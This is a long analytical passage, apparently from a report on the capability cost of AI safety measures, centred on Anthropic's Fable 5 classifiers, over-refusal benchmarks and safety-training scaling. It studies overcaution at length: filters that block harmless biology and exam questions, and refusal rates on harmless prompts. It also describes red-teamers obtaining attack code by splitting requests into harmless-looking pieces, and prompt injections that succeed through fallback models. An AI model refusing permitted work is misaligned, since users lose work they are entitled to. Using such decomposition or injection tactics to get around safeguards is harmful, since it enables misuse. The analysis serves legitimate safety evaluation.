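The same filter can seem to intervene often or rarely, depending on whether the rate is per session, per task or per message. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which agents receive a finished program and its documentation and have to write code that behaves the same way. When several agents worked together, the fallback model handled at least one turn in 72% of runs, but less than 1% of all turns.

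A long job is likely to be blocked at least once even if the filter rarely triggers. If each turn has a 0.5% chance of a block, independently of the others, a run of 254 turns has a 72% chance of at least one. This may hardly matter if blocked turns fall back to a weaker model, because that model handles only a turn or two. If a block ends the job instead, 72% of runs will fail.

Some users got a refusal that could end the job. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of the first version, used Fable through Claude Code and got an error message, with no fallback answer, for each blocked question. It warns that where one agent supervises others, a single such error can stop the whole session. The formula for the loss leaves this out because it treats each task as separate.

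### Why the first biology filter was so strict

The same test measured how often the classifiers blocked harmless exam questions. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and the prompts asked for only the letter of the right answer.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
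| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

In total, the filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same set-up, so the wording of the prompt did not cause the blocks. One blocked question was about natural selection in a population of giraffes, and another was about infrared spectroscopy.

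The 36% figure depends on which subjects were chosen and is a poor guide to ordinary use. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large for chance to explain.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on purpose, although the test describes the blocked questions as a misfire. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could help a well-informed attacker develop a biological weapon, and that such an attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also involve dangerous material. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic therefore blocked clearly harmful requests, requests that could be either harmful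 or legitimate, and a wide safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. The blocked giraffe question is a margin cost, in the terms used for the delivery robot.

Anthropic accepted this loss mainly to avoid a delay. It could release the model at once with a crude, strict filter, or hold it back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. The two options were about equally bad for biologists, because Opus 4.8 would answer most biology questions either way. Early release was clearly better for programmers and lawyers. Users therefore lost less capability to the strict filter than they would have lost to a delay. They would have lost even less if Anthropic had released the model early with a looser filter, but the risk of misuse would have been greater.

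About two months after launch, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. It rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block so that they described harmless uses in detail. It also asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. If it caught as many of these requests as the old one, then at least 85% of the old fallbacks in those tests were requests that Anthropic had no lasting reason to block, and most of the original loss in biology was avoidable with more work. The update also replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, which reduces the loss further because blocked requests now go to a stronger model.

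The change helped professional biologists much less. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly reach Fable, but requests involving virology, toxicology or the design of molecules still fall back. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that kind of request, so a toxicologist's legitimate question can be blocked without being counted.

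The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also found the first filter excessive. He wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it sent a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to Opus 4.8, though he still thought Fable was obviously the best model.

### Version 5.1: a five-point gap

The US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after someone found a way around their safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Users soon complained that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking group traced the decline to the classifier, which was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users who don't know that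 a second model is answering can therefore mistake a stricter filter for a worse model.

With version 5.1, Anthropic published scores for both forms of the model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This newer edition has 66 tasks and emphasizes subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up code on graphics processors.

| Model | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
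| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, a loss of about 8%. In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". This suggests that Anthropic tested with an older filter than the one it released. If so, the gap overstates what users of Fable 5.1 lost.

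The 5.1-point gap is also only a rough estimate of the loss. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.5, and the true loss could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 10 points. The footnote does make it very likely that there was some loss.

paddo argues that the whole loss fell on work that the cybersecurity filter was never meant to touch, because none of the listed subjects is cybersecurity. Anthropic's list describes the test's emphasis and may not cover all 66 tasks, so a few could involve security. But most of the loss was probably a side effect. Writing low-level code for a graphics processor can look a lot like the work of an attacker.

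Fable 5 had scored about 3 points below Mythos 5 on the same test (42% against 45%). The larger gap in version 5.1 may be chance, but the gap can also grow without any change to the filter. If the main model improves and the fallback model does not, m − f increases, and each blocked task lowers the score by more.

Anthropic scored some other tests more harshly. According to paddo, it gave both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero on any OSWorld or AutomationBench task where the safeguards intervened. These scores fairly describe a system without fallback, but they understate the performance people get in Anthropic's apps and can't be compared directly with blended scores from other tests.

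Anthropic says the released version of the 5.1 filter produces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than its predecessor, and that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the improvement comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders. The model may not look for them in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step in an attack.

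Fable 5.1's filter still triggers more often than Opus 5's, including on purely defensive programming. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at attacking systems. A more capable model may therefore get a more conservative filter, even when the developer has become better at building filters.

Almost all of the needless blocking comes from the extra classifiers, which Anthropic can adjust without retraining the model. With the classifiers switched off, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of Anthropic's harmless but sensitive test requests when given the app's standing instructions, and none without them.

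Version 5.2 followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that Fable and Mythos are again the same model and that their safeguards differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis now includes fallback in the name of the system it tests, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives that system a score of 65 on a revised index, the highest of 74 models. Fable's filter therefore does not prevent it from leading a general ranking, but how much higher the same model would score without the filter cannot be determined from a blended score.

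### What the filters prevent

The loss must be weighed against how much harder the filters make it to misuse the model. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. The company spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a working attack program from Fable alone. It obtained four by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model for the most dangerous steps. Blocking those pieces would have required a much broader filter, because each one resembled ordinary programming or teaching.

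Sending requests to a fallback model makes the system more useful than refusing them, but it can make the system less safe. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or file. In one set of programming tests, the classifiers sent 64% of the requests to a fallback model. Paddo reports that every successful attack in that set came through the fallback model, and that none of the 2,826 answers from Fable itself was compromised. In tests where the agent operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a fallback model.

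paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the system. The figures alone do not establish this, because the classifiers choose which requests to divert. If they diverted the most dangerous ones, the fallback model faced harder attacks than Fable did. A fair test would give the diverted requests to Mythos as well.

Anthropic's alignment tests are better evidence because they compare Fable and its fallback models with Mythos alone. Fable did slightly worse because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Refusing flagged requests outright would avoid this problem, but it would also block the harmless requests that the fallback models now answer.

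### Access for vetted users

A filter, like the model itself, usually cannot check who is asking. In July, security responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that safety guardrails could not tell defenders from attackers, according to paddo. Vetting users lets the developer remove the filter for those who are unlikely to misuse the model.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filter, so that vetted users would regain only the abilities their work requires.

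The programmes opened slowly. When version 5.1 came out in September, the programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants, all from US organisations. Anthropic had promised security professionals access to Mythos 5.1 "in the near future" and recommended Opus 5 until then. The difference between the two models was large for people who write attack programs to test systems. On a set of known Firefox crashes, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

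By November, organisations working in either field could apply for Mythos through programmes that Anthropic described as recently expanded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Those that Anthropic accepts should avoid most of the loss from the filters, though they still have to spend time applying and waiting. Independent researchers, small companies and people outside the United States may find it harder to qualify, so the loss could fall mostly on them.

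Early reports from security workers were discouraging. paddo cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who had joined the cybersecurity programme and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another commenter said the programme lifts safeguards for whole organisations, not individual users. These are two anecdotes from September, before the expansion.

Anthropic also offers some of the blocked ability through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it. Customers receive the findings but cannot give Mythos other instructions, so most other uses stay blocked.

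## Do the losses shrink with larger models and better methods?

Anthropic's biology filter triggered about 85% fewer fallbacks after two months of extra work, so some losses shrink quickly. Larger models might also lose less than small ones under the same safety training, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that better methods reduce losses.

### Early results on model size

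The first experiments suggested that the loss would disappear as models grew. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a good assistant. Small models typically did worse on language and programming tests with the prompt, presumably because it confused them. Larger ones scored about the same either way. This was a mild test, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

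Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the models' parameters through training and found that scores on almost all language tests improved, though the benefit depended on model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, summarises the result as a loss for models below about 10 billion parameters and a gain for those with 13 and 52 billion. But the training taught the models to be helpful as well as harmless, so the gain doesn't show that a large model can learn to refuse without losing capability.

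### The same method at several sizes

Results from newer experiments are less consistent. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of safety training to three reasoning models from the same family. The table shows how many points each model lost on average across five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with negative numbers indicating gains.

| Safety training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
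|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (imitating reasoned answers) | 2.49 | 4.04 | 4.65 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning) | 1.96 | 5.55 | 8.99 |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | 1.73 | 3.75 | 0.86 |
| SAVeR² | −1.45 | 0.68 | −0.49 |

With Alpha-Align, the loss grew from 4% of the original score to 12%. With GRPO, it rose and then fell. The SAVeR² differences are too small to show a trend. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.67 points.

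Xie and colleagues trained two sizes of the s1.1 reasoning model on the short refusals from the *Safety Tax* study. On the three tests that both sizes took, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 46.6 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 26.3. When each model was trained on refusals it had first rewritten in its own words, the losses were 9.2 and 8.8 points. The larger size therefore reduced the loss mainly under the cruder method, though two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

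Over-refusal doesn't seem to follow size either. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models sensitive and harmless questions about the cultures of 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Across 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and this gap was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. Within two model families, however, each further stage of training widened the gap.

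*aiXamine* (2026) also compared models within families and concluded that how a developer trains a model affects the balance between safety and usefulness more than the model's size does. But it found that very small models may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour. A model that can only learn to refuse anything about poison will refuse more harmless requests than one that can learn the exceptions.

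### How much computation robustness needs

Even if a larger model loses no ability, making it safe may take more computation. Canale describes this effort with a power law:

B(N) = a × N^α

Suppose the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target is B = aN^α, where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants to estimate. If α is 0.6, a model 100 times as large needs about 16 times as much safety training. If pretraining effort grows 100-fold, the ratio of safety training to pretraining falls by a factor of about six. With the same growth in pretraining, an α above 1 would make that ratio rise.

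Canale estimated the exponent α at 0.60, using data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) on adversarial training for text classifiers, such as spam detectors. The target was to let no more than 10% of attacks succeed while keeping accuracy on ordinary text within 2 points of its starting value. From the smallest classifier, with 7.6 million parameters, to the largest, with 2.6 billion, the computation needed to reach this target fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining computation, although the absolute amount rose about 33-fold. The smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated their figures and exaggerated the benefit of size.

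Attackers can keep an advantage even as the relative burden of safety measures falls. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did at every model size it studied, though it suggests that larger defended models might eventually reverse this.

Canale then trained Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct particular faults, again requiring general knowledge scores to stay within 2 points of where they started. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). It grew with an exponent of 0.48 for risky stated goals, such as seeking power, and 0.83 for agreeing with whatever the user believes. The last estimate is too uncertain to show whether larger models have an advantage.

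These averages make the largest models look better than they are. Much of the advantage came from comparing medium-sized models with very small ones, which often lost general knowledge before they reached the target. When Canale allowed the exponent to vary with size, it was close to 1 at 72 billion parameters for both false answers and risky goals, though the estimates are rough. With an exponent of 1, safety training would take a constant share of the budget.

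Image classifiers show how expensive it can be to rely on size alone. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of network on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. They used the results to design the classifier that now leads RobustBench, correctly classifying 73.71% of attacked images. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human accuracy, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 leading processors about 3,000 years.

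Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some had turned into convincing pictures of something else. Without the 727 images, the classifier's score rises to 79.49%. The human sample was tiny, but training cannot teach a classifier to recognize an object that the image no longer shows.

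Larger networks and more data also improved accuracy on ordinary images, so there is no sign that extra computation trades one kind of accuracy for the other. A classifier with 79 million parameters scored 93.11% on ordinary images and 71.59% under attack, while the much larger leader scored 93.68% and 73.71%. On ordinary images, the leader trails the older undefended network on RobustBench's list by only 1.10 points, but it trails the best undefended classifiers, which now score close to 100%, by about 6 points.

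Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. The gap between defended and undefended systems could therefore widen as computing budgets grow, on tasks where undefended systems still have room to improve. Better methods can improve results without more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter classifier beat the previous record holder by about 1 point with the same training computation and less than a third of the parameters.

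### Averaging and projection

For language models, one of the simplest remedies is to average the model from before alignment training with the one from after it. Each parameter becomes

new value = (1 − s) × value before + s × value after

where s is between 0 and 1. If a parameter was 0.40 before training and 0.60 after it, setting s to 0.5 gives 0.50. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), after finding that human-feedback training lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging gave a better balance between alignment and retained ability than the other methods they tried. It still requires a choice of balance, because a smaller s recovers more ability but also undoes more of the training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a slight loss remained.

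Newer methods try to prevent the damage during training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first run 1,000 ordinary examples of common sense, mathematics and programming through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer. They then find the directions that these inputs hardly use. At each step of safety training, they keep only the part of the update that lies along those unused directions. If W is a layer's weights, K the recorded inputs and Δ the change, the method chooses Δ so that ΔK = 0. Then

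(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on the recorded examples stays the same.

Suppose part of a model multiplies two inputs by weights of 2 and 1 and adds the results, and the second input is always zero in mathematics problems. Safety training would add 0.3 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second. The method cancels the first change and keeps the second. A mathematics input of (5, 0) still gives 10, whereas the full update would give 11.5. A harmful request with the input (1, 3) gives 6.2 instead of 5, so training can still change how the model responds to it.

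The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SafeRLHF and W-DOOR are earlier safety training methods. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Training | MATH | Following instructions | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.80 | 94.35 | 13.83% | 41.88% |
| SafeRLHF | 44.63 | 57.02 | 32.25% | 37.95% |
| W-DOOR | 37.15 | 75.96 | 0.51% | 15.00% |
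| Null-space method | 75.05 | 94.33 | 0.50% | 19.54% |

W-DOOR is the most useful comparison because it made the model about as safe as the null-space method did, and slightly safer on SORRY-Bench. It halved the model's MATH score, which the null-space method left intact, so nearly all of that loss came from W-DOOR itself rather than from making the model safer. The result was a little worse for Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose instruction-following score fell from 96.15 to 93.23.

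Niu and colleagues prove that their method preserves general abilities, but only for the recorded inputs. Ordinary inputs use nearly every direction at least slightly, so the method treats a direction as unused when its use falls below a small threshold. When Niu and colleagues recorded more general examples, the model kept more ability but became less safe, because fewer directions were left for safety training. The trade-off remains, though at a much better level. Their main comparison does not test for over-refusal.

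Sun and colleagues use a looser form of projection in SAVeR². They first train the model on 100 examples of reasoning about whether a request is safe. They then select moderately difficult problems for reinforcement learning, in which another model grades whether the reasoning addresses safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. They also train the model on mathematics, programming and other reasoning throughout.

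At each step, the method calculates one update for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If they pull in opposite directions, it changes the safety update to

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

For example, if the safety update is (3, −1) and the reasoning update is (0, 2), the method removes the −1 and leaves (3, 0). If the two don't conflict, it leaves the safety update unchanged. To avoid removing too much of the safety update, it also favours reasoning examples that conflict with safety the least. This makes safety training more effective, but it gives the least protection to the reasoning most at risk from that training.

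Losses on individual tests can be larger than the near-zero averages in the earlier table, although Sun and colleagues describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.76 to 33.73, and small gains on three other tests made up for less than half of that drop. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score for safe reasoning rose from 37.98 to 72.99, while its general knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

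Some of the loss also moved from reasoning to over-refusal. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts on three tests designed to provoke refusals. After training, it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% with extra training against over-refusal. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match the version that refused 47.67%. The version with the extra training was still far safer than the original model, but slightly less safe than those scores suggest.

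### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues changed only the safety examples and kept the rest of the training, including the algorithm, the same. The model to be trained first rewrites each safety example, handling the reasoning and the answer separately. If the rewritten text is too long or comments on the task itself, a filter restores the original.

The table gives average accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 57.8% before safety training, with three sets of safety examples.

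| Safety examples | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from the short refusals but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. With the rewritten short refusals, the model gave safe responses to 96.3% of harmful requests, down from 99.5%.

The best result came from combining rewritten refusals with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of the LoRA method that Lee and colleagues used. Accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's, and safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. Oddly, QLoRA training on the original refusals left safety unchanged. The combination looks promising, but a repeat of the experiment should test for over-refusal, because ordinary training on 1,000 short refusals made the model stop answering about half of XSTest's harmless questions, all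 of which it had answered before.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A developer can also prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Far less further training is usually enough to undo safety training applied to a finished model.

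Filtering is meant to remove knowledge of the filtered subject, but it removes that knowledge for vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer can switch off a classifier for a vetted laboratory but cannot restore filtered knowledge in the same way. The laboratory could supply the missing documents in its prompts, since the filtered models could still use information they were given. An attacker with those documents could do the same, so filtering alone is not enough for a model that can search the web.

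*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the training data instead of removing any, to give the model better tendencies from the start. It reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. But the method leaves dangerous knowledge in place, so it cannot replace filtering.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much a filter can improve with continued development. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a 2024 prototype, no one found a general way around it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation for ordinary service.

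Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters that increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. In the newer system, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. This design, together with probes that read the model's internal activity, made the system 40 times cheaper to run than a version that examined every exchange in full. The filters on Fable 5.1 have the same two-stage design.

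### Could the losses grow again?

All of these improvements reduce method cost or margin cost. If two methods make a model equally safe and one preserves more ability, the other removed some unnecessarily. But these improvements don't show how much ability a model would still lose under the best possible method, so necessary cost could stay the same or even grow while every method improves.

There is a good argument that the losses will grow as models become more capable. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs a biology filter that a weaker model doesn't, and the filter removes abilities the weaker model never had. Anthropic reported a filter that blocked one request in 2,000, which must have let most biology through. A few months later, it launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked nearly all biology, because the new model was more dangerous. It later gave Fable 5.1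 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity than Opus 5 for the same reason. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most of the open families it tested, which may also push developers towards stricter safeguards.

Canale gives a mathematical version of the argument. When several risks need correcting, the correction that grows fastest with model size eventually makes up most of the total, even if it starts out tiny. Suppose one correction takes 1% of the training budget and grows with the square root of model size, while another takes 0.01% and grows as size to the power 1.5. If the budget grows in proportion to model size, then for a model 10,000 times as large, the first takes 0.01% and the second takes 1%. The problem would not have been visible in tests on small models. None of the exponents Canale measured was clearly above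 1. However, when the trainer didn't know what triggered a hidden behaviour, safety training failed to remove it from four of the five models tested, so no exponent exists for that risk.

A more serious risk does not always take more training data to correct, though. Before correction, the share of Qwen2.5 answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But in two of three runs, the largest model needed only 128 to 256 training examples to fix this, no more than some much smaller models.

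Users can also be better off with a new model even when the loss is larger. Suppose an old model answers 60% of biology questions correctly and needs no filter. Its successor could answer 85%, but a filter blocks a fifth of the questions, so users get 68%. The loss grows from zero to 17 points, but the average user still gains 8. A virologist whose questions all fall within the blocked fifth gets nothing from the new model and has to keep using the old one.

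## How much of the measured loss comes from the benchmarks?

The same safety constraint on the same AI system can show a small or large capability loss, depending on which cost budget, baseline, scoring rule or set of questions the tester picks. For some results, we can calculate how much that choice changed the measured loss.

### The size of the budget

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Most of their agents learned the constraint from comparisons between episodes, but one, trained with the Lagrangian method, received the true cost. They gave harder tasks a larger cost budget, then repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 for every task. The table shows the results for the agent that received the true cost.

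| Task | Usual budget | Reward with usual budget | Reward with budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (running under a speed limit) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Humanoid (the same) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Tightening the budget cut reward by 62% on Push and by 71% on Button, where none of the four methods earned more than 2.62. Goal kept its reward only because its budget was already 20. For the running robots, quadrupling the budget raised reward by only 6–7%. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform budget is uninformative because it is too loose for some tasks and too tight for others.

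Nothing in the simulation makes 20 collisions acceptable and 35 unacceptable, so a designer could choose either limit on Push and report the loss that results. The rule itself probably doesn't require the reward to be as low as it was at 20. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's study, people controlling a robot by keyboard earned a reward of 7.46 on a Safety-Gymnasium pushing task without any safety violations. If the two versions of the task are similar, the tighter limit mainly exposed a weakness in the training methods. Li and colleagues report no results for an unconstrained agent, so their figures show how the reward changes with the limit but not the whole loss at either limit.

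### Whether the task tempts the agent

A constraint costs nothing when the most rewarding behaviour is already safe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to check for this when an agent learns from recorded episodes. For a budget κ, they calculate

ε = (highest reward in any recording with cost ≤ κ) − (highest reward in any recording with cost ≥ κ)

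Suppose the budget is 20, the best recording within it earned a reward of 90, and the best one over it earned 85. Then ε is 5, and an agent that only pursues reward will probably learn to behave safely. If someone adds a recording that earned 130 at a cost of 60, ε falls to −40, and safety appears to reduce reward by 40 points even though the task and budget haven't changed.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary unconstrained algorithms earned high rewards safely when ε was large, and did worse as ε fell. ε only works for comparing sets of recordings from the same task, and a few lucky episodes can distort it.

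The same issue affects agents that learn by trial and error. In Walker Pathway at level 2, the unconstrained agent had no incentive to exceed the budget, whereas Point Circle at level 3 rewards crossing the boundary. Designers have good reason to build tasks like Point Circle, because a task can only test whether a method enforces a rule if the agent has an incentive to break it. But a benchmark full of such tasks will overstate the loss in ordinary work, where the reward is less often near a hazard.

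### Reward earned by breaking the rule

An unconstrained baseline usually keeps the reward it earns by breaking the rule. That reward should count only if someone would benefit from it in practice. In Precipice Plunge, the unconstrained agent earned reward by jumping into a cave and hurting itself. The jump may be worth the full reward if the owner only wants a sensor at the bottom, but much less if the robot then has to do a day's work there.

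Suppose an unconstrained hospital robot makes 100 deliveries a day but hits someone every ten working days, after which the hospital takes it out of service for two days. It makes 1,000 deliveries in 12 days, or about 83 a day. A constrained robot that makes 80 a day therefore loses about 3 deliveries a day. A simulation in which the robot carries on after each collision would put the loss at 20.

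Some violations produce real benefits. A speeding car gets its passenger home sooner, and the measured loss should include the time saved because the passenger gives it up when the car slows down. The danger to other people counts as harm that the constraint prevents. Subtracting it from the baseline's reward as well would count it twice.

### Three questions out of thirty

In the *Safety Tax* study, training on reasoned refusals lowered the main model's AIME 2024 score from 40% to 30%. AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from 12 right answers to 9. The standard error, a measure of how far a score might be from the model's true accuracy on problems of this kind, is

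√( p (1 − p) / n )

where p is the score and n the number of problems. That is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 points, before training and 8.4 points after it. If the two runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(8.9² + 8.4²), or about 12.2 points. The 95% range for the true change therefore runs from a loss of 34 points to a gain of 14.

Both versions of the model attempted the same problems, which can make the comparison more precise. The strongest evidence of a loss would be if the model failed three problems it had solved before the training and solved no new ones. But if the training had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The test would need about 180 problems for a fall from 40% to 30% to equal two standard errors. Repeating the test would reduce the effect of chance in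 each attempt, but not the effect of which 30 problems the test contains.

This doesn't undermine the study's main result, because the model's score on MATH-500 fell by 42.8 points, or about 17 standard errors, after training on short refusals.

Refusal rates are uncertain in the same way. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) gives 95% intervals of up to ±4.4 points for a test with 500 prompts and ±3.1 points for one with 1,000. A reported two-point drop in over-refusal on a test of either size may be due entirely to chance, unless the rates were very low to begin with.

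Testing too few models can also create an apparent trade-off. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared how well models avoided carrying out harmful tasks with how well they recognised records of harmless activity as harmless. Across the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that safer models raised more false alarms. Across 18 models, it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

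### Harmless prompts that may not be harmless

A test of over-refusal depends on the labels that mark its prompts as harmless. *aiXamine* describes how language models produced the labels for OR-Bench. One model rewrote toxic prompts into supposedly safe ones, and three others acted as judges and voted on whether each result was safe. When they voted that a prompt was unsafe, another model answered it, and the prompt still went into the test if the judges considered the answer safe. A refusal is also a safe answer, so this step could have let in prompts that a model ought to refuse.

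*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 20 volunteers judge a random tenth of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The majority considered about 51% harmful, and opinion was close to evenly split on 32%. Nearly all the volunteers objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online without being detected, although a dissident might need the answer. XSTest's safe prompts drew far fewer objections, from an average of 17% of volunteers.

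Zhang and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of how much the labels matter. The first column below treats all the sampled OR-Bench prompts as harmless, and the second includes only those that most volunteers considered harmless. The percentages are approximate.

| Model | Refused, all prompts | Refused, prompts judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 27% |
| Phi 3.5 | 41% | 29% |
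| Qwen2.5 | 31% | 11% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 18% | 2% |

For three of the five models, the volunteers' labels cut the over-refusal rate by more than half. But the volunteers were not experts, and a person can find a prompt offensive without thinking that a model should refuse it. In *OR-Bench*, two experts labelled all 1,319 hard prompts and between them flagged only 38, or 2.9%. The gap between 2.9% and 51% is too large to be chance, so the two groups must have applied different standards. The second column therefore shows how sensitive the rates are to the labels, but it is weaker evidence of what the rates should be.

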